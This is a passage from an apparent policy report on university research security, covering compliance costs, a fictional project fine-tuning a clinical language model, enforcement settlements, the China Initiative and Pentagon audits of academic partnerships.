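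These figures are rough. COGR represents universities, most of the 25 institutions had medical centres, and part of the cost is staff time moved from other work. The disclosure estimates also leave out the four-part security programme, which COGR planned to cover in a second survey. The figures give a fair idea of the scale, but they are a poor basis for setting the budget of a college without a medical school.

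A few hundred thousand dollars is a much larger burden for a university that receives $5 million in federal grants than for one that receives $500 million. At a workshop described in the National Academies' *Assessing Research Security Efforts in Higher Education* (2025), one speaker said that Northeastern University, which is not a small institution, had 1.5 full-time-equivalent employees supporting research security compliance. Another speaker cited a COGR survey that put actual overheads at 76% for institutions with less than $50 million in federal grants.

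Smaller institutions are exempt from the full programme, but not from compulsory training, export law or the limits on sharing data. They meet these requirements mostly by using free material. The NSF lets researchers take its training online and download certificates, so a college doesn't need its own training software. The NSF is also spending $67 million over five years on the SECURE Center, which published two reference tables in August 2026 comparing the restricted lists and risk factors of five funders. AIRI, an association of independent research institutes, says its members have taken part in many of the centre's activities.

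The White House guidelines also tell agencies to offer technical help and to avoid disadvantaging smaller institutions when awarding grants. That helps with forms, but a small college still needs someone who can read a data agreement and recognise an export-control problem. Canada's 2022 budget set aside C$125 million over five years to help universities build their capacity to assess research security risks.

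### One project from application to release

Suppose in December 2026 Dr Osei, a fictional computer scientist at a large American university, is preparing an NIH application. She wants to fine-tune an open-weight language model on the discharge notes of 40,000 patients at a nearby hospital, so that it can summarise a patient's history for emergency doctors. Dr Karimi, the Iranian-born Canadian postdoc, would do the training. A university hospital in Singapore would test the model at its own expense. The team wants to publish the paper, code and weights.

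Andrew Read, Penn State's head of research, would probably tell Osei to talk to the security office early. At a July meeting, he named AI among the areas where researchers should pause and evaluate the risks, according to WPSU's *Penn State head of research alerts faculty to increased federal scrutiny*. But no single office can answer all the questions her project raises.

| Question, in order | Who answers | Record kept | Likely result |
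|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Have senior staff trained and disclosed their outside posts and funding? | Grants office | Certificates and disclosure forms | Application can go ahead |
| 2. Is the Singapore hospital on a restricted list? | Research security office | Dated screening result | No match |
| 3. What will the team share? | Library or research data office | Data management and sharing plan | Code for everyone; notes only through the American hospital |
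| 4. Does the American hospital's contract limit publication or staff? | Contracts and export offices | Signed agreement | Acceptable after two changes |
| 5. May the team use the notes? | Ethics board and hospital privacy office | Board's decision and list of approved users | Yes, without names, on secure machines |
| 6. May Dr Karimi use the unreleased weights? | Export office | Note explaining the exemption | Yes, without a licence |
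| 7. Is the downloaded model safe to run? | IT security | Version, checksum and licence | Yes, in a safe format on an isolated machine |
| 8. Could the fine-tuned weights reveal patients? | Hospital privacy office | Results of the team's tests | Not ready for public release |
| 9. What may go to Singapore? | Export and hospital privacy offices | Export classification and user agreement | Weights under agreement, but no notes |
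| 10. What may the team publish? | Dr Osei, with advice from the other offices | Approved version and date | Paper and code now; weights only if a later version passes |

At a small college, one grants officer might have to answer half of these questions. Stony Brook University gives researchers a single form for requesting a review and, in its guide, asks them to start by identifying what they want to share, who will receive it and what restrictions apply. This works well if the researcher knows enough to fill in the form. Osei might not realise that the weights could contain patients' notes, and would then describe them only as software.

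**People and partners.** Osei and the other senior staff need current training before the university can submit the application. If it is rejected and Osei reapplies more than a year later, they will have to repeat the training. NIH requires Karimi to take it only if Osei lists her as senior or key staff, but she should take it anyway because she will handle both the notes and the weights.

The university should ask Karimi about her current posts and funding, not her birthplace. The Fogarty International Center, NIH's global health arm, describes a process in which a compliance office assesses the foreign affiliations that researchers disclose, and some international scholars may need a management plan before they can collaborate. If Karimi still had an unpaid post at a university in Tehran, such a plan might require her to give it up or keep that university's staff away from the project.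 Her birthplace alone would not be a reason for a plan.

The Singapore hospital passes the list check, but NIH will probably treat its part as a foreign component because its doctors expect to be co-authors, so Osei should describe their work in the application. If the hospital wanted NIH money, she would have to use a more complicated application, in which each foreign project has its own leader and a separate linked award. At a university with rules like Oregon's, the hospital's senior researchers would also need security training. Osei therefore has a practical reason to let the hospital pay for its own tests.

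The first conflict, between open data and the hospital's restrictions, appears in the data management and sharing plan. NIH expects researchers to share as much of their data as they appropriately can, but the American hospital's draft agreement forbids the team to pass the notes to anyone. If the data office helps Osei write an ambitious plan while the contracts office accepts the hospital's terms, she will have made conflicting promises to NIH and the hospital.

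The offices can usually resolve this without asking NIH for an exception, because NIH policy allows researchers to limit access for legal, ethical and privacy reasons if the plan explains them. Osei could promise in the plan to share the code, the test results and a few hundred invented notes, which would let others run the code but not repeat the study. The real notes would stay with the hospital, where other researchers could apply to use them. The data office should ask the hospital to commit to considering these applications, because otherwise the plan would offer outsiders access that nobody has agreed to give.

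Since 1 October 2026, NIH has required grant holders to report on data sharing in their annual progress reports and to tell the agency about changes to an approved plan, according to Harvard Medical School. If the hospital tightens its terms in the second year, Osei can't stop sharing without telling NIH.

The paper poses fewer problems. NIH requires authors to deposit the accepted manuscript in its public archive, where anyone can read it from the day of publication. NSF ended its 12-month delay on public access for awards issued from 22 January 2026, according to the University of Maine's *National Science Foundation Policy Update (NSF PAPPG 24-1 Supplement 2)*. Making the paper open access doesn't oblige Osei to release the weights.

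The second conflict is about Karimi, who is supposed to train the model. Suppose the American hospital's lawyers, worried about foreign access, propose that only US citizens may see the notes and that the hospital must approve the paper. Either clause could end the project's exemption from export controls, even if the lawyers see both as ordinary caution. The first would also remove Karimi from the project.

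The citizenship clause also conflicts with rules against discrimination. The CHIPS and Science Act bars research security measures from targeting or discriminating against people because of their race, ethnicity or national origin, and the White House guidelines would have large universities certify that they have safeguards. Federal agencies have been slow to check their own safeguards, and in January 2026 GAO recommended that the five largest funders of outside research assess whether theirs work against discrimination in security reviews.

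The contracts office should ask what risk the hospital wants to prevent. If the hospital is worried that someone might copy the notes, the agreement can limit access to named people who have completed privacy training, and require that the notes stay on a secure system that records what each user does. This protects patients better than a citizenship test, because an American can copy a file as easily as a Canadian can. The hospital could have 30 days to identify any patient information that the team must remove from the paper, instead of a veto over publication.

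Most hospitals would probably accept this, since they employ many foreign doctors. If this one refused, the university could look for another source of notes, or treat the project as restricted research and ask the export office to check everyone's access. A citizenship limit in a federal contract would be harder to change. If a law required it, the contracts office couldn't negotiate it away, and Osei would have to decide whether to take the work on those terms.

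Before anyone outside the team receives the model's weights, Karimi tests whether the model has memorised patients' notes. She had mixed 200 invented notes into the training data, and the finished model completes nine of them almost word for word, so the hospital's privacy office is likely to refuse a public release. The hospital's agreement applies to the model, but NIH's limits on generative models don't, because the team used none of NIH's controlled-access genomes.

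The export office let Karimi use the weights because the team meant to publish them. The refusal means this version will stay private, so the office must classify the weights before she continues using them or anyone sends them to Singapore. It will probably find that nobody needs a licence. The check might take an afternoon, but someone has to tell the office about the decision, which everyone else regards as a privacy matter.

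The Singapore doctors can still test the model if their hospital signs the data agreement and keeps the weights on a secure machine. The Justice Department's bulk data rule doesn't prevent this unpaid exchange. Meanwhile, Karimi can remove duplicate notes and train a new version with differential privacy. If that version passes the tests and still writes useful summaries, the team can publish its weights.

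The team can publish the paper and code in the meantime, after checking that the code contains no passwords or pieces of real notes. The paper should explain why the weights are missing and how other researchers can apply to use them.

Osei could also ignore all this advice. A university's software can stop her from applying for a grant if her training is out of date, but it usually can't stop her from uploading a model to a public website from her own laptop. The simplest safeguard is to require, in the hospital agreement, the privacy office's written approval before any weights leave the secure system, and to give the team no way to export them without that approval.

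## Enforcement and its effects on research

When an American university pays for a research security failure, it is usually because a grant application left out a professor's foreign ties. No published university settlement seems to concern the release of an AI model, dataset or code. Enforcement also affects which partners universities keep, and in 2026 the Pentagon began to press universities directly about their partners.

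### How breaches come to light

The evidence in enforcement cases is often in the university's own files. C.K. Shum, a climatologist at Ohio State University, had reported posts at Chinese institutions to his department every year since at least 2014, according to the Department of Justice's August 2026 *Settlement Agreement* with the university. In September 2019 Ohio State learned that he had also joined a Thousand Talents programme, but it didn't tell NASA and the NSF until 2023. The government contends that grant applications and payment requests left out these ties and those of other people in his laboratory. Ohio State denies the allegations.

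Employees can also start a case under the False Claims Act, the main US law against defrauding the government. It lets them sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. A former technology chief at a Penn State laboratory brought such a suit over the university's cybersecurity. Outsiders can check author affiliations in published papers against lists of restricted institutions, as congressional investigators have done.

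The 2025 defence act also requires the Pentagon to periodically examine research awards. If officials suspect that someone has knowingly worked with an institution on the Section 1286 list, they must notify that person. AAU notes that the law provides for an appeal.

Funding usually stops before any lawsuit ends. Higher Ed Dive reports that Ohio State suspended Shum's right to lead projects, halted spending on the grants and repaid nearly $255,000 in January 2024. The university dismissed him two years later.

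### What universities have paid

The Department of Justice accused Stanford of omitting foreign support for 12 faculty members from proposals to five federal agencies. The department's *Ohio State University Pays Over $875,000 to Resolve Allegations* describes an earlier case about one professor's foreign affiliations and support. Penn State's case was about computer security, according to Onward State's *Penn State Agrees To Pay $1.25 Million To Resolve False Claims Act* (2024).

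| University | Year | Payment | Allegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeton | 2021 | $54,000 | Exported animal pathogen samples without licences |
| Ohio State | 2022 | $875,689 | Omitted a professor's foreign ties and support |
| Stanford | 2023 | $1.9 million | Omitted foreign support for 12 faculty members |
| Penn State | 2024 | $1.25 million | Failed to meet cybersecurity terms in Pentagon and NASA contracts |
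| Ohio State | 2026 | $2.1 million | Omitted Chinese ties and funding in one laboratory |

These cases were all settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true. Penn State's is the most relevant to a laboratory that keeps model weights private under a defence contract, because the university paid to settle allegations of missing safeguards, regardless of whether anything had been stolen.

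The settlement sums are small for large universities. NASA alone gave Ohio State $10.1 million in fiscal 2025, so the prospect of losing future grants is probably a stronger deterrent than the settlement.

Ohio State's 2026 agreement also leaves the university open to further action. The whole $2.1 million counts as restitution, meaning the return of grant money, and includes $215,369 from the 2024 repayment. In exchange, the government dropped its civil claims for fraud, breach of contract, payment by mistake and unjust enrichment. It kept the right to pursue the university under the False Claims Act, bring criminal charges, bar the university from federal funding and pursue Shum himself.

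Ohio State took about four years to tell the agencies about the problem, so its case offers little evidence of how the government would treat a university that reported within weeks. Other universities might still conclude from it that reporting a problem brings little protection.

### Export penalties and prosecution

Princeton reported 37 export violations of its own and agreed to a fine and audits. The university case most relevant to AI laboratories' concerns is that of John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor who worked on an Air Force drone project. He let Chinese and Iranian graduate students see restricted technical data. A jury convicted him in 2008, and he was sentenced to four years in prison. The State Department's arms rules covered the data, and the project was not open research.

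Prosecutors have brought AI-related cases against company employees. In 2024 they charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with stealing files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Those files were trade secrets, unlike a model that a university has posted online.

Britain has so far relied on warnings. In September 2026, MI5 issued an alert about a Chinese research funder. Peter Mathieson, head of the University of Edinburgh, then said that, in MI5's view, academics with past links had committed no offence because nobody had told them the work was high-risk. *MI5 has made ‘I didn’t know’ harder*, published by continentalwire, cites the Guardian for this and for MI5's preference for public deterrence over individual cases. China's embassy called the allegations groundless.

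Academics who keep working with the funder take a greater risk. Kingsley Napley points to a separate offence of obtaining a material benefit from a foreign intelligence service, which could plausibly cover a research grant. Mondaq notes that transferring controlled technology abroad without permission can also be a crime in Britain.

The US Justice Department's China Initiative (2018 to 2022) shows the risk of prosecutors treating undisclosed ties as a sign of spying. According to Military Times, about 30% of its 77 cases involved academics accused of hiding Chinese partners or money, but often they had no duty to disclose the ties or the ties didn't exist.

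A jury convicted the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber in 2021 of lying about his part in a Chinese talent programme, among other charges. But prosecutors dropped all charges against Gang Chen, an engineer at MIT, and courts threw out every conviction of Franklin Tao, a chemist at the University of Kansas. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative in February 2022, acknowledging that the initiative had contributed to a perception of bias.

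### Two people for 27,000 awards

The Pentagon had few staff to check the academic research it funded. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of DoD Policies and Procedures to Protect National Security Academic Research* (2025), completed in May, was classified until journalists obtained it through a records request. Its main finding, according to Military Times, was that two employees oversaw more than 27,000 awards, or about 13,500 each. At one hour per award, each employee would need almost seven years of full-time work to review their share once.

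About 80% of the Air Force transactions that the inspector general sampled lacked documents that can reveal problematic relationships. The Air Force and DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, admitted that they had not checked each year, as required, whether researchers named in progress reports were in banned talent programmes.

When a form was missing, the Pentagon couldn't have known whether the researcher had a foreign tie, and the inspector general concluded that Pentagon agencies could be at greater risk of foreign influence.

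### The House committee's 1,400 papers

*Fox in the Henhouse*, a September 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, identified about 1,400 papers published between June 2023 and June 2025 that acknowledged Pentagon funding or support and involved Chinese institutions. Just over half had a partner in what the committee calls China's defence research and industrial base.

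The investigators started with Dimensions, Digital Science's commercial database of publications, and then looked up the Chinese authors and institutions, mostly in Chinese-language sources. They define the defence base broadly, including every university that China's defence science agency helps to run, so a co-author from any department of Shanghai Jiao Tong counts as part of it.

The committee and the press have given different figures for the same investigation:

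| Source | Papers | Papers with defence-linked partners | Grants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee's report | About 1,400 | Over 700 | Over 300 |
| Committee's press release | Over 1,400 | About 800 | Worth over $2.5 billion |
| Associated Press story | 1,400 | More than half | Some 700, worth over $2.5 billion |
| Chairman's later statement | About 2,400 | More than half | Not given |

The press release is the House Select Committee on China's *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), and The Mining Journal (2025) carried the Associated Press story. The last row comes from *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*. Someone may have confused 700 papers with 700 grants, but that wouldn't explain the extra thousand papers.

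The $2.5 billion is also easy to misread because it appears to be the full value of the grants, rather than the amount spent on the papers. It works out at about $1.8 million per paper, far more than most papers cost. A large grant can support dozens of papers, of which perhaps only one has a Chinese co-author.

Most of these collaborations were apparently legal. The Mining Journal notes that federal law did not prohibit research with many of the institutions the committee flagged. Many of the grants also predate the ban in the 2025 defence act. The committee argued that the Pentagon should have forbidden such work anyway.

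One of its case studies is close to AI. Researchers in Texas and Arizona wrote a paper with colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong and Beihang universities on Markov decision processes, a mathematical way to choose a series of actions when their results are uncertain. The Navy, the Army and NASA funded the American researchers, and the Navy's grant was for planning missions for swarms of autonomous machines. Beihang has been on the Commerce Department's Entity List since 2001 because of its work on rockets and drones.

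The committee makes a fair point about the choice of partner, and says the project may have broken the Wolf Amendment's limits on NASA's dealings with China. But the paper is public, so Beihang's engineers could have read it without helping to write it. Working on the project might have given them early access, working code or advice about what had failed, but the committee doesn't show that they received any of these.

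### Alleged errors and what co-authorship can show

University representatives told Military Times that the committee, which used AI tools for part of its work, had made two mistakes. It named a Wuhan laboratory as the sponsor of a collection of nine essays, although the laboratory had supported only one, which had no American authors or federal funding. It also treated a Chinese military author's paper on single-electron transistors as Pentagon-funded, when the paper only referred to work that the US military had funded. Committee officials declined to comment.

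Two errors among 1,400 papers would not change the committee's overall findings. But the transistor paper seems to be the committee's fourth case study, and investigators presumably checked their published examples more carefully than the other papers.

A joint paper is decent evidence that people worked on the same project and agreed to share credit. Many joint papers with one military university can justify asking what else the partners shared. Co-authorship doesn't show who did the work, whether the Chinese and American authors ever spoke to each other, or whether anyone saw unpublished data. Hogan Lovells' *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* points out that some international authors make only minimal contributions.

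Timing also causes errors. If a postdoc finishes her experiments in Ohio, moves to Shanghai and gives her new address when the paper appears a year later, a database would record a collaboration with Shanghai, though all the work took place in Ohio. Toby Smith of the Association of American Universities says that investigators in the China Initiative made this kind of mistake by treating old ties as current.

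Joint papers are also a poor measure of leaks of AI technology, because an engineer can download a model's weights without co-authoring a paper.

Besides counting joint papers, the committee describes a Chinese doctoral student at Duke University who allegedly passed proprietary research on a prototype "invisibility cloak" to China, causing Duke to lose patents and royalties. Duke's faculty had approved his collaboration with a Chinese laboratory, and prosecutors never charged him. But a case like this supports the committee's concerns better than a higher count of joint papers would, because it involves a specific technology and a traceable loss.

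### The January 2026 memorandum

The Pentagon responded with a memorandum from Emil Michael, its research chief, dated 9 December 2025 and announced the following month. The Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research* lists the main steps:

- a ban on research awards to companies on its list of Chinese military companies
- a shared database of risk reviews for the whole department
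- automated vetting and continuous monitoring "where practicable"
- more spot checks of awards and more training for security staff

The memorandum also ordered a damage assessment of selected cases, including some that the House committee had raised. The assessment was due to start within 45 days, by 23 January 2026, according to the House Select Committee on China's *New Pentagon Research Security Initiatives Announced Following Select Committee Investigations* (2026). Military Times describes it as a year-long exercise, so it may finish early in 2027.

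Software can match names faster than two people can. Jeffrey Stoff, a former intelligence analyst who supplied data to the House committee, thinks AI suits simple work such as comparing disclosure forms with blacklists, but he wants people to check the results. He argues that the Pentagon still needs more staff who know Chinese and understand the rules.

False alarms could easily swamp those staff. Suppose 1% of the 27,000 awards hide a serious problem, and a program catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest:

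- real problems flagged: 270 × 0.90 = 243
- harmless awards flagged: 26,730 × 0.05 ≈ 1,337

About 85% of the flags would be false, and two reviewers would each have about 790 cases. The percentages are hypothetical, but the same difficulty arises whenever serious problems are rare.

Researchers can't check how often the real system errs. The Pentagon told Military Times that it does not disclose its criteria or how it weights them. Gisela Perez Kusakawa of the Asian American Scholar Forum, which represents Asian American academics, said the department had not explained what data the tools would collect or asked for the community's views. She also worried about ethnic profiling. Secrecy makes the system harder to evade, but it also makes it harder for wrongly flagged researchers to correct mistakes. The department could publish error rates without disclosing its criteria.

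### The audits of 30 universities

On 17 August 2026, less than a month after updating the Section 1286 list, the Pentagon ordered 30 universities to audit their ties to the listed institutions and to organisations associated with renamed Confucius Institutes. To remain eligible for future federal research money, the universities had to report their findings, assess whether sensitive or export-controlled research was exposed, and end problematic partnerships by 31 August.

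The Pentagon ordered audits at 30 institutions, including MIT, Harvard and Berkeley but also much smaller ones such as Drake University, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Research-Security Audits at 30 Academic Institutions*. Officials didn't say why they chose these universities, DefenseScoop reports.

On 19 October the Pentagon announced that all 30 institutions had "fully mitigated" the relationships they had found, with more than 80 "termination-related actions". Military Times' *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (2026) reports that officials praised seven universities for going beyond the minimum.

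That total averages fewer than three actions per university. The Pentagon's statement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Announces Research Security Mitigation Results From Academic Institutions*, doesn't break the total down by field or define an action, which could mean ending a joint laboratory or cancelling a dormant student exchange. The Vanguard USA says that news reports didn't establish how many actions involved listed institutions, and that the Pentagon gave no sign that any of the 30 universities would lose funding.

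The audits show that universities respond quickly when their funding is threatened. The Pentagon announced no cases of theft, leaked data or misused models, so the audits don't show how much technology was at risk. The "precautionary" terminations are harder to justify, since a university with two weeks to report has a strong incentive to drop a harmless partner instead of investigating it.

### Whether enforcement discourages legitimate work

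A British study published in September 2026 looked at how academics respond to such pressure. The Manchester Institute of Innovation Research's *Building resilience in international research collaboration* describes a seven-month, UKRI-funded project in which researchers used publication records to find academics with international partners, then ran a survey and in-depth interviews. The survey covered 450 academics, according to a conference session on the results, *Creating a research security culture* (2026).

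TransforM's *Understanding Academic Responses to Research Security* (2026) found that tighter security measures can have a "chilling effect" on collaboration, Times Higher Education reports. It also says that awareness and contact with colleagues matter most in getting academics to follow security practices. This suggests that universities might achieve more by working through trusted colleagues in each department than by adding compulsory forms.

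A survey like this can show that academics feel discouraged and say they have changed their plans, but not whether the projects they abandoned would have leaked anything. An academic who dropped a risky military partner could give the same answer as one who dropped a harmless cancer study.

British academics and security specialists also disagree about how to interpret such answers. RUSI's commentary discusses another study, in which most academics were satisfied with how they managed security problems. The study interprets this as a sign that officials exaggerate the threat, while the commentary suggests that academics may need a "wake-up call". Satisfaction is weak evidence for either view, since people who have missed a problem are usually satisfied too.

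*Caught in the crossfire* (2023), by Xie, Lin and colleagues, examines fear linked to the China Initiative. It analyses a survey of 1,304 scientists of Chinese descent at American universities, carried out in the winter of 2021–22. About 72% did not feel safe as academic researchers, and 61%, or nearly 800 people, had thought about leaving the country. These percentages may be too high for the whole group, because the Asian American Scholar Forum ran the survey and worried scientists may have been more likely to reply.

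Jia, Roberts and colleagues used publication records instead in *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (2024). They compared American life scientists who had collaborated with researchers in China to similar scientists whose collaborators were elsewhere, before and after NIH began investigating foreign ties in 2018. Afterwards, the work of those with collaborators in China was cited less than the comparison group's. This is better evidence of lost research than a survey, but it covers medicine and biology, not AI, and citations are an imperfect measure of value.

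Of about 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions in 2019 and had papers at the AI conference NeurIPS, 87% were still in the United States in 2025, according to Carnegie Endowment figures cited by Military Times. But fewer new researchers seem to be leaving China. The share of China-educated NeurIPS authors who were still in China rose from about 30% in 2019 to 58% in 2022 and 68% in 2025, according to a tally by the Economist. Better jobs in China could explain much of the rise, which continued after the China Initiative ended.

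Collaboration has not declined everywhere. Times Higher Education reports that British Council researchers found China's share of Britain's international AI collaborations had grown from 18% in 2018 to 24%. Some British academics may still have held back, since China now produces so much AI research that the total could grow anyway.

In the United States, by contrast, collaboration with riskier partners has become less common. Digital Science (2026) examined more than 3 million federally supported papers from 2016 to 2025 and found that the share with an author from a restricted institution fell by 30% between 2018 and 2025. Only 2% of researchers had both an American and a restricted affiliation in the same year. The company sells research data, including the database that the House committee used, so it has a commercial interest in more screening, though its finding that exposure is modest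 and falling doesn't obviously serve that interest.

The 30% fall could include both successful deterrence and lost research. The rules may have ended some dangerous partnerships and scared some researchers away from harmless ones, while the pandemic may have kept others from collaborating. Separating these effects would require examining what the partners had been working on and why they stopped.

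Some effects of research-security controls don't appear in publication records. Checking a co-author's employer, for example, takes time away from research even if the collaboration goes ahead. In a Digital Science survey of 380 academics and university staff in 70 countries, 45% said they spent more time on research security than five years earlier, according to Times Higher Education.

### Whether anyone has measured the harm prevented

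None of these studies measures how much theft or misuse the rules have prevented. At a 2025 National Academies workshop, Jason Day, a Pentagon research security official, said there was an urgent need to understand the policies' impact. Counts of audits, terminations and dollars repaid don't measure prevention, because an agency could raise all three by enforcing the rules more aggressively without preventing any theft or misuse.

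Prevented theft is hard to count because it leaves no victim. But officials could learn more than they do now by choosing projects at random, investigating each one thoroughly, and recording how often a foreign tie had led to the transfer of unpublished material. Repeating this every few years would show whether the problem was shrinking. The 30 audits can't serve this purpose because nobody outside the Pentagon knows how it picked the universities. The Pentagon's damage assessment could show how much harm some past collaborations did, but it covers only cases that had already caused alarm.

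Rice University has received an NSF grant to lead what Newsroom America calls the first national survey to quantify foreign influence in American higher education. The survey could provide some of the missing evidence if the researchers ask about both failed and successful attempts at influence and about abandoned projects, but it would capture only what respondents had noticed.

### Penalties can't recall copies

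Enforcement after a breach works poorly for AI models. Suppose a student on Dr Osei's hospital project ignores the privacy office and posts the unapproved weights on a Friday evening, and 400 people download them before the university has them taken down on Monday. The hospital can sue for breach of contract, the university can discipline the student, and NIH can withhold money from the grant, but the 400 copies will still work.

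Some people who downloaded the model will be in countries where no American court can reach them, and most will have done nothing unlawful. The university can ask them to delete their copies but cannot check whether they did.

The size of the penalty may also bear little relation to the damage. Ohio State repaid grant money, so a project with a small grant that leaked a dangerous model could lead to a smaller repayment than a large project that leaked nothing. The process is also slow. The grants in Ohio State's 2026 settlement went back to 2012, and an AI model from 14 years ago would be obsolete.

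Punishment can deter other researchers, but only if they know the rule and expect to get caught. Once a model is online, removing it quickly matters more. Taking a file down after an hour might leave five copies in circulation instead of 400, so funders should treat a team that reports a mistaken upload immediately more leniently than one that does not report it. A student who expects to lose her career for admitting a mistake has a strong incentive to delete the page without telling anyone.
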